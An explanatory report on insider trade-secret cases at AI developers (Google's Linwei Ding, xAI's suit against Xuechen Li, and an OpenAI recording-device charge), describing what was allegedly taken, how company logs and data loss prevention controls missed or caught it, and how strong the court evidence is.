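# Insider trade-secret cases at AI developers and the detection gaps they exposed

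## What counts as an insider trade-secret case at an AI developer?

An insider trade-secret case is a prosecution or lawsuit over confidential business information that someone allegedly took from a company while authorized to work there. Several have involved AI developers since 2024. A federal grand jury indicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in March 2024. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer after staff found a recording device in a conference room. The three cases differ in what the person allegedly took or tried to take, how the company found out, and how much has been proved.

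### Insiders, secrets and exfiltration

Here, an insider is a person with authorised access to a company's premises, systems or information, such as an employee or contractor. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a guidance page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the word more broadly to include people who used to have access, and its examples include vendors, custodians and repair staff. CISA also counts unintentional harm as an insider threat, and its longer guide, revised in September 2026, covers workplace violence as well as data, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The cases at AI developers concern only the deliberate taking of information.

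A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The statute, in the U.S. Code (2021), covers "all forms and types" of business and technical information, "whether tangible or intangible". The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal juries in California and other western states, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, adds two points that matter for AI work. First, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but skills and talents developed on the job cannot. An engineer who changes employers may therefore use their skill at rescuing failing training runs, but perhaps not the exact settings of last month's run. Second, a compilation of public information can be a trade secret if someone has combined the information in a novel way.

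Security controls hinder theft, and under the "reasonable measures" test they also help a company establish in court that it had a trade secret. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accordingly lists the company's precautions, from background checks to disk encryption.

Exfiltration is moving confidential material out of the company's control, by any channel. The US standards institute NIST defines it more narrowly, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system" (reproduced in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration*, 2025). That definition fits a file upload but fits a secretly recorded conversation badly, because the words were never in a system.

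An insider already has access, so the early part of a theft can look like ordinary work, whereas an outside hacker must first break in with a stolen password or a software flaw and may be detected doing so. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, compared the search for such insiders to looking for "needles in boxes of needles". Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, differs from both because the rival only needs to be able to query the model and no employee has to help.

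Press leaks and whistleblowing are harder to separate from insider theft because the physical act may be identical. In each case an employee may copy a document and take it out of the building, so a computer record of the copying would seldom show which one occurred. They differ in where the document goes and why. A leaker wants a journalist to publish the material, whereas a whistleblower wants a regulator or the public to learn of suspected wrongdoing. US trade-secret law grants immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. In the cases covered in this report, prosecutors or the employer allege that the purpose was private or commercial, or at least not a protected one.

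### What an AI developer can lose

xAI says in its complaint that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, including "model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts, know-how". A company has every reason to draw that list long in a lawsuit, but the range is realistic, and the things on it differ enormously in size.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they let whoever holds them run the model. The leading American developers mostly don't disclose the size of theirs, but openly released Chinese models indicate the scale. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the weights of that 2.8-trillion-parameter model at 1.56 terabytes. The two DeepSeek V4 models take up 865 and 160 gigabytes, according to 4o4-ai. A thief who gets away with weights has a finished product. RAND (2024), a US research institute, judged that the thief would then need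 only computing power, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves might reveal. The developer's restrictions and monitoring would no longer apply. RAND knew of one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

Source code is far smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts a complete custom training pipeline at tens of thousands of lines. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up two megabytes, less than many phone photographs. A rival that had the code and the machines to run it could skip much of the engineering.

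Training methods can be smaller still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some improvements fit into a few sentences of ordinary conversation. They see no strong correlation between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. The most important ideas have no natural "size defense". Methods also exist in code, internal documents, meetings and people's heads at the same time.

A rival that steals a method can apply it to every model it trains from then on, although it can't run the method as it could run stolen weights. The RAND study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have made each of its later models better. The study also cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance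 about every eight months. At that rate, a year's lead in methods is equivalent to having nearly three times the computing power. A thief needs computers, data and engineers to use a method, but one without them could still sell it. Some methods lose their advantage within weeks because other people discover them too.

Training data is bulky. RAND repeated a rumour that OpenAI used more than ten terabytes for GPT-4. Much of the raw text comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so a developer seldom has exclusive access to it. How the developer chooses, cleans and mixes the data is more secret, and a novel compilation of public pages may still be a trade secret. A rival that took the compilation would save the labour of filtering, and might learn from a page or two of notes which sources were worth using.

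The Google case concerned chip and data-centre designs. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages on Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. As plain text, that might be six megabytes, and drawings would add to it. A rival could use the documents to copy design decisions that took Google years, but it would still need a great deal of money and a manufacturer. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used" the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

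Trade secrets can also include business plans, such as release dates, prices, planned features and the people the company hopes to hire. A competitor that knew these plans could launch first or undercut the price, and xAI alleges that its rivals could use what it lost to pre-empt its products. Conversations can reveal technical secrets as well as plans, and an hour of talk comes to about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes of text. Officials say the OpenAI recorder was an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

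Because of these differences in size, a limit on data volume protects model weights better than it protects smaller files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold its weights. The company explained that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, since a thief must either move a conspicuous amount at once or take a very long time. Under a hypothetical limit of ten gigabytes a day per laptop, it would take 156 days to copy out Kimi K3 and 16 days to copy out the smaller DeepSeek model. The training pipeline, the two thousand pages and the meeting notes could all be sent out within seconds, and the day's total would still look normal.

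### The stages of a case and the records they leave

Most cases have five stages. Each stage can leave a record, but the company may not keep it or look at it.

| Stage | What happens | Records it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The insider opens files, enters rooms or searches internal tools | Sign-in and file logs, door-badge entries, camera footage, search queries |
| Collection | The insider gathers material in one place, such as a work laptop | Logs of downloads and copying, new files on the device |
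| Transfer out | The material passes beyond the company's control | Network logs, security alerts, records at the receiving account, a physical device |
| Departure | The insider resigns or the company ends the job | Resignation letter, signed exit certificate, date on which access ended |
| Discovery | The company learns of the taking | The alert or tip, investigators' notes, a letter demanding the material back |

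Discovery can come before the employee leaves. In the OpenAI case, it came while the engineer still worked there, and prosecutors cite records that include camera footage and queries to a productivity tool (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). Records also differ in what they can show. An exit certificate shows that a departing employee claimed to have returned everything to the company, but not whether the claim was true.

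Detection lag is the time from the first known taking of material to the company's first awareness of it. xAI alleges that Li copied its files on 25 July 2025 and that the company found out on 11 August, a lag of 17 days. The true lag may be longer, because earlier takings may be unknown, and the discovery date usually rests on the company's own account. A company can discover a taking quickly and still lose its secret, because when a transfer takes seconds, even a one-hour lag is too long to stop it. Early discovery does give the company a chance to recover the material before the person passes it on or starts work somewhere else.

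Four kinds of control affect that lag. One is a log, an automatic record of actions on a computer, network or door. A line in a log might hold an account name, the title of a chip drawing and the time. A log shortens the lag only if a person or a program reads it, and many companies read their logs closely only in a look-back review, a search of an employee's past activity that usually follows a resignation or a suspicion.

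Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects files or traffic and warns of or blocks transfers of protected content. If an engineer attaches a document marked confidential to a private email, the software can hold the message and alert the security team. DLP depends on recognising the content, and it cannot detect secrets shared in a face-to-face conversation.

Egress control limits where data may be sent from company devices and networks. A simple version stops a work laptop from connecting to personal cloud storage, whatever the file. Anthropic has a related control that limits how much data can leave in a given time, rather than where it goes.

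Least privilege means giving each person access only to what their job requires, so that someone who tunes a chatbot's tone can't open the chip drawings. It acts earlier than the other controls, by reducing what an insider can collect. It is hard to apply in a young company where everyone does a bit of everything. xAI says that Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, had access to components across its entire technology stack. For model weights, Anthropic also uses two-party authorisation, which means an employee cannot get access without a second person's approval.

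### What a charge, a complaint and a verdict are worth

Almost everything the public knows about these cases comes from court papers or from press releases based on them, and some of those papers deserve much more weight as evidence than others.

A criminal complaint is an accusation that an investigator swears to before a judge. It must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, which is far less than proof. It can also leave out facts, as an FBI agent did in an affidavit in an unrelated case, explaining that its only purpose was to show probable cause. The OpenAI case began with a complaint that charges an engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept speech. The engineer is presumed innocent. This report includes the case because of the insider and the alleged target, although the charge is not trade-secret theft. The Google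 charges came in an indictment, which is also an allegation but is issued by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears only the prosecution's side.

A civil complaint is one party's account of a dispute, untested when filed. If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff need only show that its version is more likely true than not. xAI's complaint says that Li, with a lawyer present, admitted the taking in two meetings and in a handwritten statement. An admission is good evidence when it comes directly from the person, especially as a guilty plea in court, but this one is weaker evidence because the complaint gives only the opposing party's report of it.

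A verdict follows a trial at which the defence can challenge the evidence. A jury unanimously convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which US law defines as stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent.

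In August 2026 the trial judge overturned part of the jury's verdict against Ding, acquitting him of the espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government, according to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. The theft convictions stand, according to the title of The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Subject to that appeal, the trial therefore proved that Ding took Google's files, but not the benefit to a foreign state that the jury also found.

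## How did a Google engineer copy AI infrastructure files for almost a year unnoticed?

Google's systems logged Linwei Ding's uploads, but the company found them only at the end of December 2023, after someone outside Google reported that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight months since the last.

Most of the dates come from two Department of Justice charging documents. The *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of trade-secret theft. The *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced it, contained seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Google's investigators and other witnesses testified to a San Francisco jury in January 2026, and The Wire China reported their testimony at length. The jury convicted Ding but didn't have to decide who scanned his badge or what he told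 an investigator, so the evidence for those details is the testimony and the indictments.

In June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdict, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Chhabria later acquitted Ding of espionage and sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network.

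### A second career in China

Ding came to Google from the chip-design industry. He signed his employment agreement on 20 February 2019 and started work on 13 May. His job was to develop software that lets graphics processors (GPUs, chips widely used to train AI) run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the machines, the software that manages them and the AI models they support.

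The engineer took a lot of notes in Apple's Notes application on his work MacBook. They ranged from a summary of a self-help book to records of chip documents, and he often pasted in text or screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website.

In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China. Over the next year and a half, the recruiter put him in touch with six companies there, to little effect. The recruiter then found Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a start-up whose plans included software to speed up AI work on GPUs. Ding had a video call with its head, Yuan Ye, in May 2022. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal account. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

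Prosecutors showed the jury a translated exchange from that August in which Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Moma and would tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding said he knew it completely. Asked about confidentiality, he answered that the documents were subject to confidentiality requirements but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He therefore knew the documents were confidential, even if he overstated how free he would be to share what he remembered.

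Ding spent nearly five months in China, from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, while Google still employed him. Starting in December, he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. His agreement with Google barred outside work directly related to Google's business, and according to the indictments, he never told the company about Rongshu.

In her closing argument, prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding's uploads followed his start-up work and that he uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, Bloomberg Government reported. The dates roughly fit. An investment firm turned Ding and Yuan down in spring 2023 because their pitch left out too many technical points. Prosecutors placed a second batch of trade-secret uploads at about the time Ding was founding a new company that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes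 AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). But the timing doesn't show that he used the documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and made the last upload in the series on 2 May. By 30 May he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and had applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips so that they act as one supercomputer. Prosecutors described Google's version as the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres.

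Ding's work laptop continued to record evidence of his outside work. On 19 August he uploaded a product video from it to his personal account, and three days later the laptop's activity logs showed a MiraclePlus executive opening the video. Prosecutors alleged that Ding was explaining Google's technology in the video. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan to investors at the MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. A company document he circulated five days later cited experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

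### What Ding took, and why the counts differ

Prosecutors sorted the stolen material into seven categories. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip Google designs for itself: the internal specifications of its main components, the design and performance of the machines built around it, and the software that makes many TPUs work together. Two more cover Google's GPU machines and their software. Google buys the GPUs from another company but designs the machines that house them and the system that connects thousands of them.

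The remaining two categories concern a network card that Google calls a SmartNIC. The card handles network traffic, which takes up part of the main processor's time in an ordinary server. A component Google designed moves data across large networks with little delay. None of the seven categories covers model weights or training data.

Reports of the case give at least five different totals, which are mostly compatible because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the fullest figures, taken from the government's case at trial.

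| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's personal account, on a first count | Department of Justice, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account, on a later count | Department of Justice, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything the government said he uploaded between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Courthouse News |
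| 105 documents | The uploaded documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | The Wire China |

The Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*, gives "more than two thousand pages", presumably rounding down the last of these figures. The alleged secrets made up about a twelfth of the documents and a sixth of the pages. The rest may have been confidential, but prosecutors didn't ask the jury to treat it as trade secrets.

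The number of files doubled between the two indictments, and neither gives a reason. The FBI had obtained the account's contents less than two months before the first indictment, so investigators may have reviewed more of them by the second. One press report of the opening statements gives a figure of 14,000 files, which is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

Ding uploaded confidential files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, but the theft charges cover only 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023.

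### How the files left, and what Google's alarms looked for

According to the indictments, Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs over Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors wrote that this "helped DING evade immediate detection".

At the time, guards patrolled Google's campus, cameras covered most building entrances, and only certain employees could enter some floors. Every device had to identify itself before joining the network, and every employee had to confirm a login with a second factor, such as a code. Ding had a valid badge, a registered laptop and a job that required the documents, so he could pass all these checks without breaking a rule.

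Google also relied on written agreements and training, neither of which could alert anyone to an upload. Ding had agreed in writing to hold Google's information in strict confidence, to use it only for Google's benefit and to keep no copies after leaving. Employees took security training when they joined and periodically afterwards.

Google's data loss prevention system "monitored and logged certain data transfers," according to the indictments, which don't mention that it blocked any. The company also logged transfers to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It collected badge times, network addresses and login records in one database, which automated tools and human analysts checked for signs of malicious activity.

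Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated Ding, explained to the jury why the uploads raised no alarm. A tool called WebProtect flagged suspicious transfers using contextual information, such as who wrote a document or which internal folder it came from. Ding's copying and pasting left that information behind. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) also reported a security manager's testimony that the pasted material no longer identified Google as its author.

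The logs still recorded the time, source account and destination of each upload. Many of the PDFs also had names that matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips, which investigators noticed once they looked.

Google's witnesses pointed to the volume of data. One system captured about three trillion data points on employees' activity a day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. If each file produced one event, the 129 files Ding uploaded on 21 May 2022 were about one in 46,500 of that day's events. At the same daily volume, his documents were roughly one event in 1.7 million over the whole series of uploads. These ratios probably overstate how hard the copying was to detect, because few employees are likely to have sent more than a hundred PDFs to a personal account in a day. Google has published no figure for how many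 did.

### December 2023, step by step

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China, but this evidently didn't block the upload. Google's security staff noticed it within six days. They counted 66 files, some with information about Google employees, and suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. The trial reports don't explain why Google detected these 66 files after missing more than a thousand others.

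Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked slightly dishevelled and didn't seem to be in the office. Ding, who had signed an investment agreement for Zhisuan 18 days earlier, said he had saved the files as evidence of his work, was not looking for a job and did not have another one.

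Ding then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, and Fuller closed the case. In the affidavit, Ding declared that he had searched all his devices and accounts for non-public information from his job and had permanently destroyed every copy.

At that point Google knew about 66 files and had an innocent explanation for them. It did not know about the first account, about Rongshu or about Zhisuan. Its logs already contained records of the earlier uploads, but Google had evidently not searched back that far, because a search three weeks later found them. The affidavit was also false. The FBI found the files in the first account in January.

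Google's records from 8 December also contained a contradiction. On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building, so that he appeared to be in California. Bloomberg Government identified the employee as one of his former interns. She told Google that Ding had asked her to scan it periodically while he was travelling. At the trial, she testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023.

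Google's system was supposed to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee's account connected from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. Both indictments list this alert among the company's protections. The Wire China reported that Google should have known from the laptop's network address that Ding was in China, but failed to flag the mismatch. The badge scans should have made his absence easier to detect, because they gave the system a record to compare with the connection from China. Neither the indictments nor the trial reports explain the failure. If badge-sharing was as common as the intern suggested, analysts may have started to discount the signal after too many false alarms, but this is a guess.

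Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing on 14 December, for a flight on 7 January. Prosecutors also showed that he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. His resignation email is dated 26 December, so the download came after he had sworn that he no longer had any copies. Google's workplace monitoring was unlikely to detect the transfer because it ran from a personal account to a personal computer. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria doubted at a hearing that the download was a theft, because he thought Ding had completed the crime by April.

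Ding's resignation email gave 5 January as his last day, and his access stayed open. On 28 December he tried to open many internal documents on Moma, including some he had no permission to view. The attempts appeared in the logs but didn't set off the investigation.

Late that night, on about 29 December according to the indictments, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. The informant's identity isn't publicly known. The information had been public for a month, because MiraclePlus had published a summary of Zhisuan's business the day after the conference. The summary included a biography of Ding that named Google and described the computing platform he had supposedly built there.

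This time Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour. At half past seven the next morning, he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. His laptop still worked, and according to its logs, he deleted the PDF files he had exported from Notes at about eight. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour later. The deletion achieved little, because he could not reach the network logs and copies of the files were still in his cloud account.

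Investigators then searched Ding's past network activity and found the uploads of May 2022 to May 2023. They also watched footage of the building entrance, saw the other employee scanning Ding's badge and questioned her. Google collected the laptop and a phone from Ding's home on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight. A second warrant, on 13 January, gave them the contents of both personal accounts.

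Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". The record supports a narrower criticism, that Google caught Ding moving files to a personal account and then took his word that there was nothing more to find.

### How secret were the documents inside Google?

Ding's lawyers conceded at trial that he had copied notes and started a business in China. They argued that the notes were not trade secrets, partly because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They told the jury that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, though press reports differ on whether that figure includes contractors. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, while others, such as a picture of a cartoon, had one they didn't need. Patents had already made some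 of the technology public. Grant Fondo, one of the lawyers, said that nobody at Google seemed to know how the labelling system worked.

The defence also disputed the documents' value. Lora Krsulich, another of his lawyers, compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the technology was valuable because Google had invested billions of dollars in building it. Steve Novak, a defence expert witness, examined all 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system, or parts of it.

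Prosecutors said in both indictments that Google restricted the trade secrets to a subset of employees whose duties related to the subject, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 readers. Both claims could be partly true if Google restricted some of the documents and left others open. The attempts of 28 December show that at least some pages on Moma were closed to Ding. On the documents' value, Priedeman cited the government's experts, who testified that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars on that work.

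The jury had to mark which documents it considered stolen trade secrets, and it convicted Ding in all seven categories. The defence's argument that many employees had access to the documents therefore failed, though it may be a largely accurate description of Google's security. Every employee had signed the same confidentiality agreement, so a widely shared document could still legally be a trade secret. But if 160,000 people are allowed to open a document, a record of an engineer opening it is no reason for suspicion.

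### The detection lag

The first known upload was on 21 May 2022, and Google learned of the series of uploads on about 29 December 2023, 587 days (a little over 19 months) later. The lag is 576 days if counted from 1 June 2022, when the period covered by the theft charges begins. Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding had copied documents over 18 months ending in April 2023, which would put the first pasting into Notes around October 2021, but at that stage the material was still on a Google laptop.

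The earlier uploads lasted 346 days, and Google found them 241 days after they stopped. At the interview on 8 December, 566 days after the first upload, Google knew only about the 66 newer files, which it had noticed within six days. The last 21 days before it found the earlier uploads came after Fuller had closed the case. In that time Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer, booked his flight and resigned.

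## How did xAI discover what its departing engineer had taken?

xAI found the copying it attributes to Xuechen Li in its own security logs after 17 days, without the kind of outside tip that had alerted Google to Linwei Ding. But Ding was still a Google employee at that point, whereas Li had left xAI ten days earlier.

No trial has tested xAI's account. Most of it comes from the complaint xAI filed against Li on 28 August 2025, with further details from xAI's September suit against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the OpenAI suit in June 2026 without letting xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

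### From the share sale to the lawsuit

Li joined xAI on 26 February 2024, the year he earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, and signed a confidentiality agreement the same day. His job was to develop and train Grok. xAI says it gave him "restricted and controlled access" to confidential documents, but he could probably see most of them because his work covered the whole technology stack.

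xAI paid Li partly in shares. In June 2025 it arranged for him to sell more than $4.7 million worth, and in July, after he asked for more cash, another $2.2 million worth. xAI says it agreed to the second sale because it valued his work and wanted to keep him.

| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to xAI | Days since the copying |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives the money from the first share sale | – |
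| 25 July | Li receives the money from the second sale and copies files from his work laptop to personal storage | 0 |
| 28 July | Li resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI | 3 |
| 1 August | Li works his last day and signs an exit certificate | 7 |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying and emails Li a demand letter | 17 |
| 14–15 August | Li and his lawyer meet xAI twice | 20–21 |
| 18 August | Li authorises a search of his devices and accounts | 24 |
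| 19 August | Li's planned first day at OpenAI | 25 |
| 28 August | xAI sues Li | 34 |

Li allegedly copied the material on a Friday and resigned the following Monday, so xAI had only a weekend to notice before it knew he was leaving. He then worked for one more week. xAI doesn't say whether it reduced his access during that week.

In its answer to the September suit, OpenAI (2025) says it sent Li an offer on Monday 28 July and that he accepted by 1 August. These dates differ slightly from xAI's, and the two accounts fit together only if Li received the offer, accepted it and resigned on the same day. OpenAI's dates would also mean that he had no formal offer when he allegedly copied the files, although an OpenAI recruiter had been in contact with him by 17 July.

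xAI could hardly have known about the recruiter, who sent Li messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It did know about the share sales, but it had arranged them itself, and an employee who turns shares into cash may simply want the cash. The resignation was the first clear sign that Li might take something with him, and by then, on xAI's account, he already had.

### What the logs showed

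xAI says it discovered the copying during a "routine review of logs" from security software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration. The software therefore recorded the transfer but evidently didn't block it. xAI doesn't say whether the software raised an alert at the time.

xAI also doesn't say how often it carried out these reviews, or whether Li's resignation prompted this one. The word "routine" suggests it didn't. A weekly review would have reached the records of 25 July by 1 August, Li's last day, so xAI either checked less often than weekly or missed the transfer the first time.

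According to xAI, Li tried to hide what he had done by deleting his browser history and system logs, and by renaming and compressing the files before uploading them. The security software's records survived, probably because such software usually keeps them on a server that employees can't reach. OpenAI says xAI later alleged that Li had visited websites about file recovery, so some browsing records apparently survived too.

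xAI's demand letter gives some idea of what the logs left out. The letter accused Li of moving confidential data to personal storage, so xAI knew that a transfer had taken place and roughly where the files had gone. It then asked him for a detailed description of the data, a copy of whatever he still had, and an account of any use or disclosure. Lawyers ask such questions even when they know some of the answers, but new file names would have made it harder to tell from a log what had left. No log at xAI could show what Li did with the files afterwards.

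In October 2025 xAI amended its complaint against OpenAI and described its controls more fully. It said it limited permissions for external transfers and monitored unusual downloads, according to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. If those controls were in place in July, the limits didn't stop Li's upload, and the monitoring took 17 days to produce a result.

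### What xAI learned from Li and his devices

Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI at its law firm's offices on 14 and 15 August. xAI says he admitted that he had taken the files on purpose, had concealed this and understood how serious it was. In the passages it quotes from its demand letter, xAI accuses him of exfiltration but doesn't mention deleted logs or renamed files. xAI may therefore have learned of those steps from Li, although the security software could have recorded some of them.

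Over the following weekend, Li let xAI hold two of his personal laptops and his phone, but not open them. On 18 August he signed an authorisation for a forensic expert to copy and search his devices and accounts. He agreed to supply all the passwords and not to change them until at least 15 September. xAI says it delayed suing because he appeared to be cooperating.

The forensic work then showed that Li had not supplied the password for the most important account, to which he had allegedly uploaded the files. xAI says he had changed it on 11 August, after receiving the demand letter. The devices also held traces of several other accounts he hadn't listed, including some to which he had uploaded xAI material. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. xAI calls this deceit, because he had used the accounts recently and had set the password only a week earlier.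 People do forget new passwords, but forgetting several accounts as well would be unusual. Only xAI's summary of the lawyer's reply is public.

On 28 August, 34 days after the alleged copying and 17 days after detecting it, xAI asked the court to make Li surrender his devices and accounts. Letters, meetings and the failed authorisation had taken up those 17 days, during which xAI couldn't examine the main account or rule out that Li had passed the files on. The judge granted a restraining order on 2 September.

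xAI's description of what Li took became more specific over time. In August it referred only to "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's, and gave no file count or size. By the hearing on 2 September, the accusation was that he had stolen xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). In October xAI alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal accounts on iCloud and GitHub, as Beck Reed Riden report. The forensic examination may have revealed more, or xAI may have known in August and chosen to say less in a public document.

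### How Li and OpenAI have responded

Little of Li's side of the story is public. Bloomberg Law reported that at the September hearing, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. That concession did not mean accepting xAI's factual claims. Bloomberg Law also reported a criminal investigation, which would give Li good reason to say nothing in the civil case whether or not he is guilty, so the lack of a public denial is weak evidence against him.

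OpenAI denies any part in the alleged theft. It says it never asked Li to download code, he never sent it any or mentioned having any, and it revoked his job offer. xAI conceded in its September complaint that Li never joined OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim in October, as reported by Beck Reed Riden, that Li had opened his personal accounts from OpenAI's network and that OpenAI learned of the code while hiring him.

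Much of xAI's case against OpenAI rested on allegations made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party suspects but doesn't know first-hand. In one, xAI suggested that a link the recruiter sent Li on 24 July, the day before the alleged copying, led to a cloud storage location. OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails in its answer and says the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, where Li had no permission to upload anything. xAI also alleged that Li had revealed confidential information in an interview presentation on 13 July, but OpenAI says no such presentation took place.

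OpenAI also says that before the suit, its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI which information was missing so that OpenAI could check whether it had received any. According to OpenAI, xAI didn't respond. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on X that his side had sent OpenAI "many warning letters", according to Courthouse News Service's *Elon Musk's xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025). Both statements could be true if the letters didn't identify the missing information.

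Lin found no factual allegations that OpenAI had induced the theft or that anyone had used stolen secrets there. In her first dismissal, in February 2026, she also wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so she didn't find that either employee had stolen anything.

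### Jimmy Fraiture and the other former staff

xAI says it discovered what it calls a wider campaign by OpenAI while it was investigating Li, according to Claims Journal (2025). Its most detailed allegations against anyone else concern another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. They appear in OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), which sets them out in order to argue that they fall short.

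Fraiture allegedly used AirDrop to copy source code from his xAI laptop to a personal device on 31 July. OpenAI says it sent him a job offer on 29 July and he had accepted by the 30th. If both companies' dates are right, he copied the code after deciding to leave, whereas Li may not have had an offer yet.

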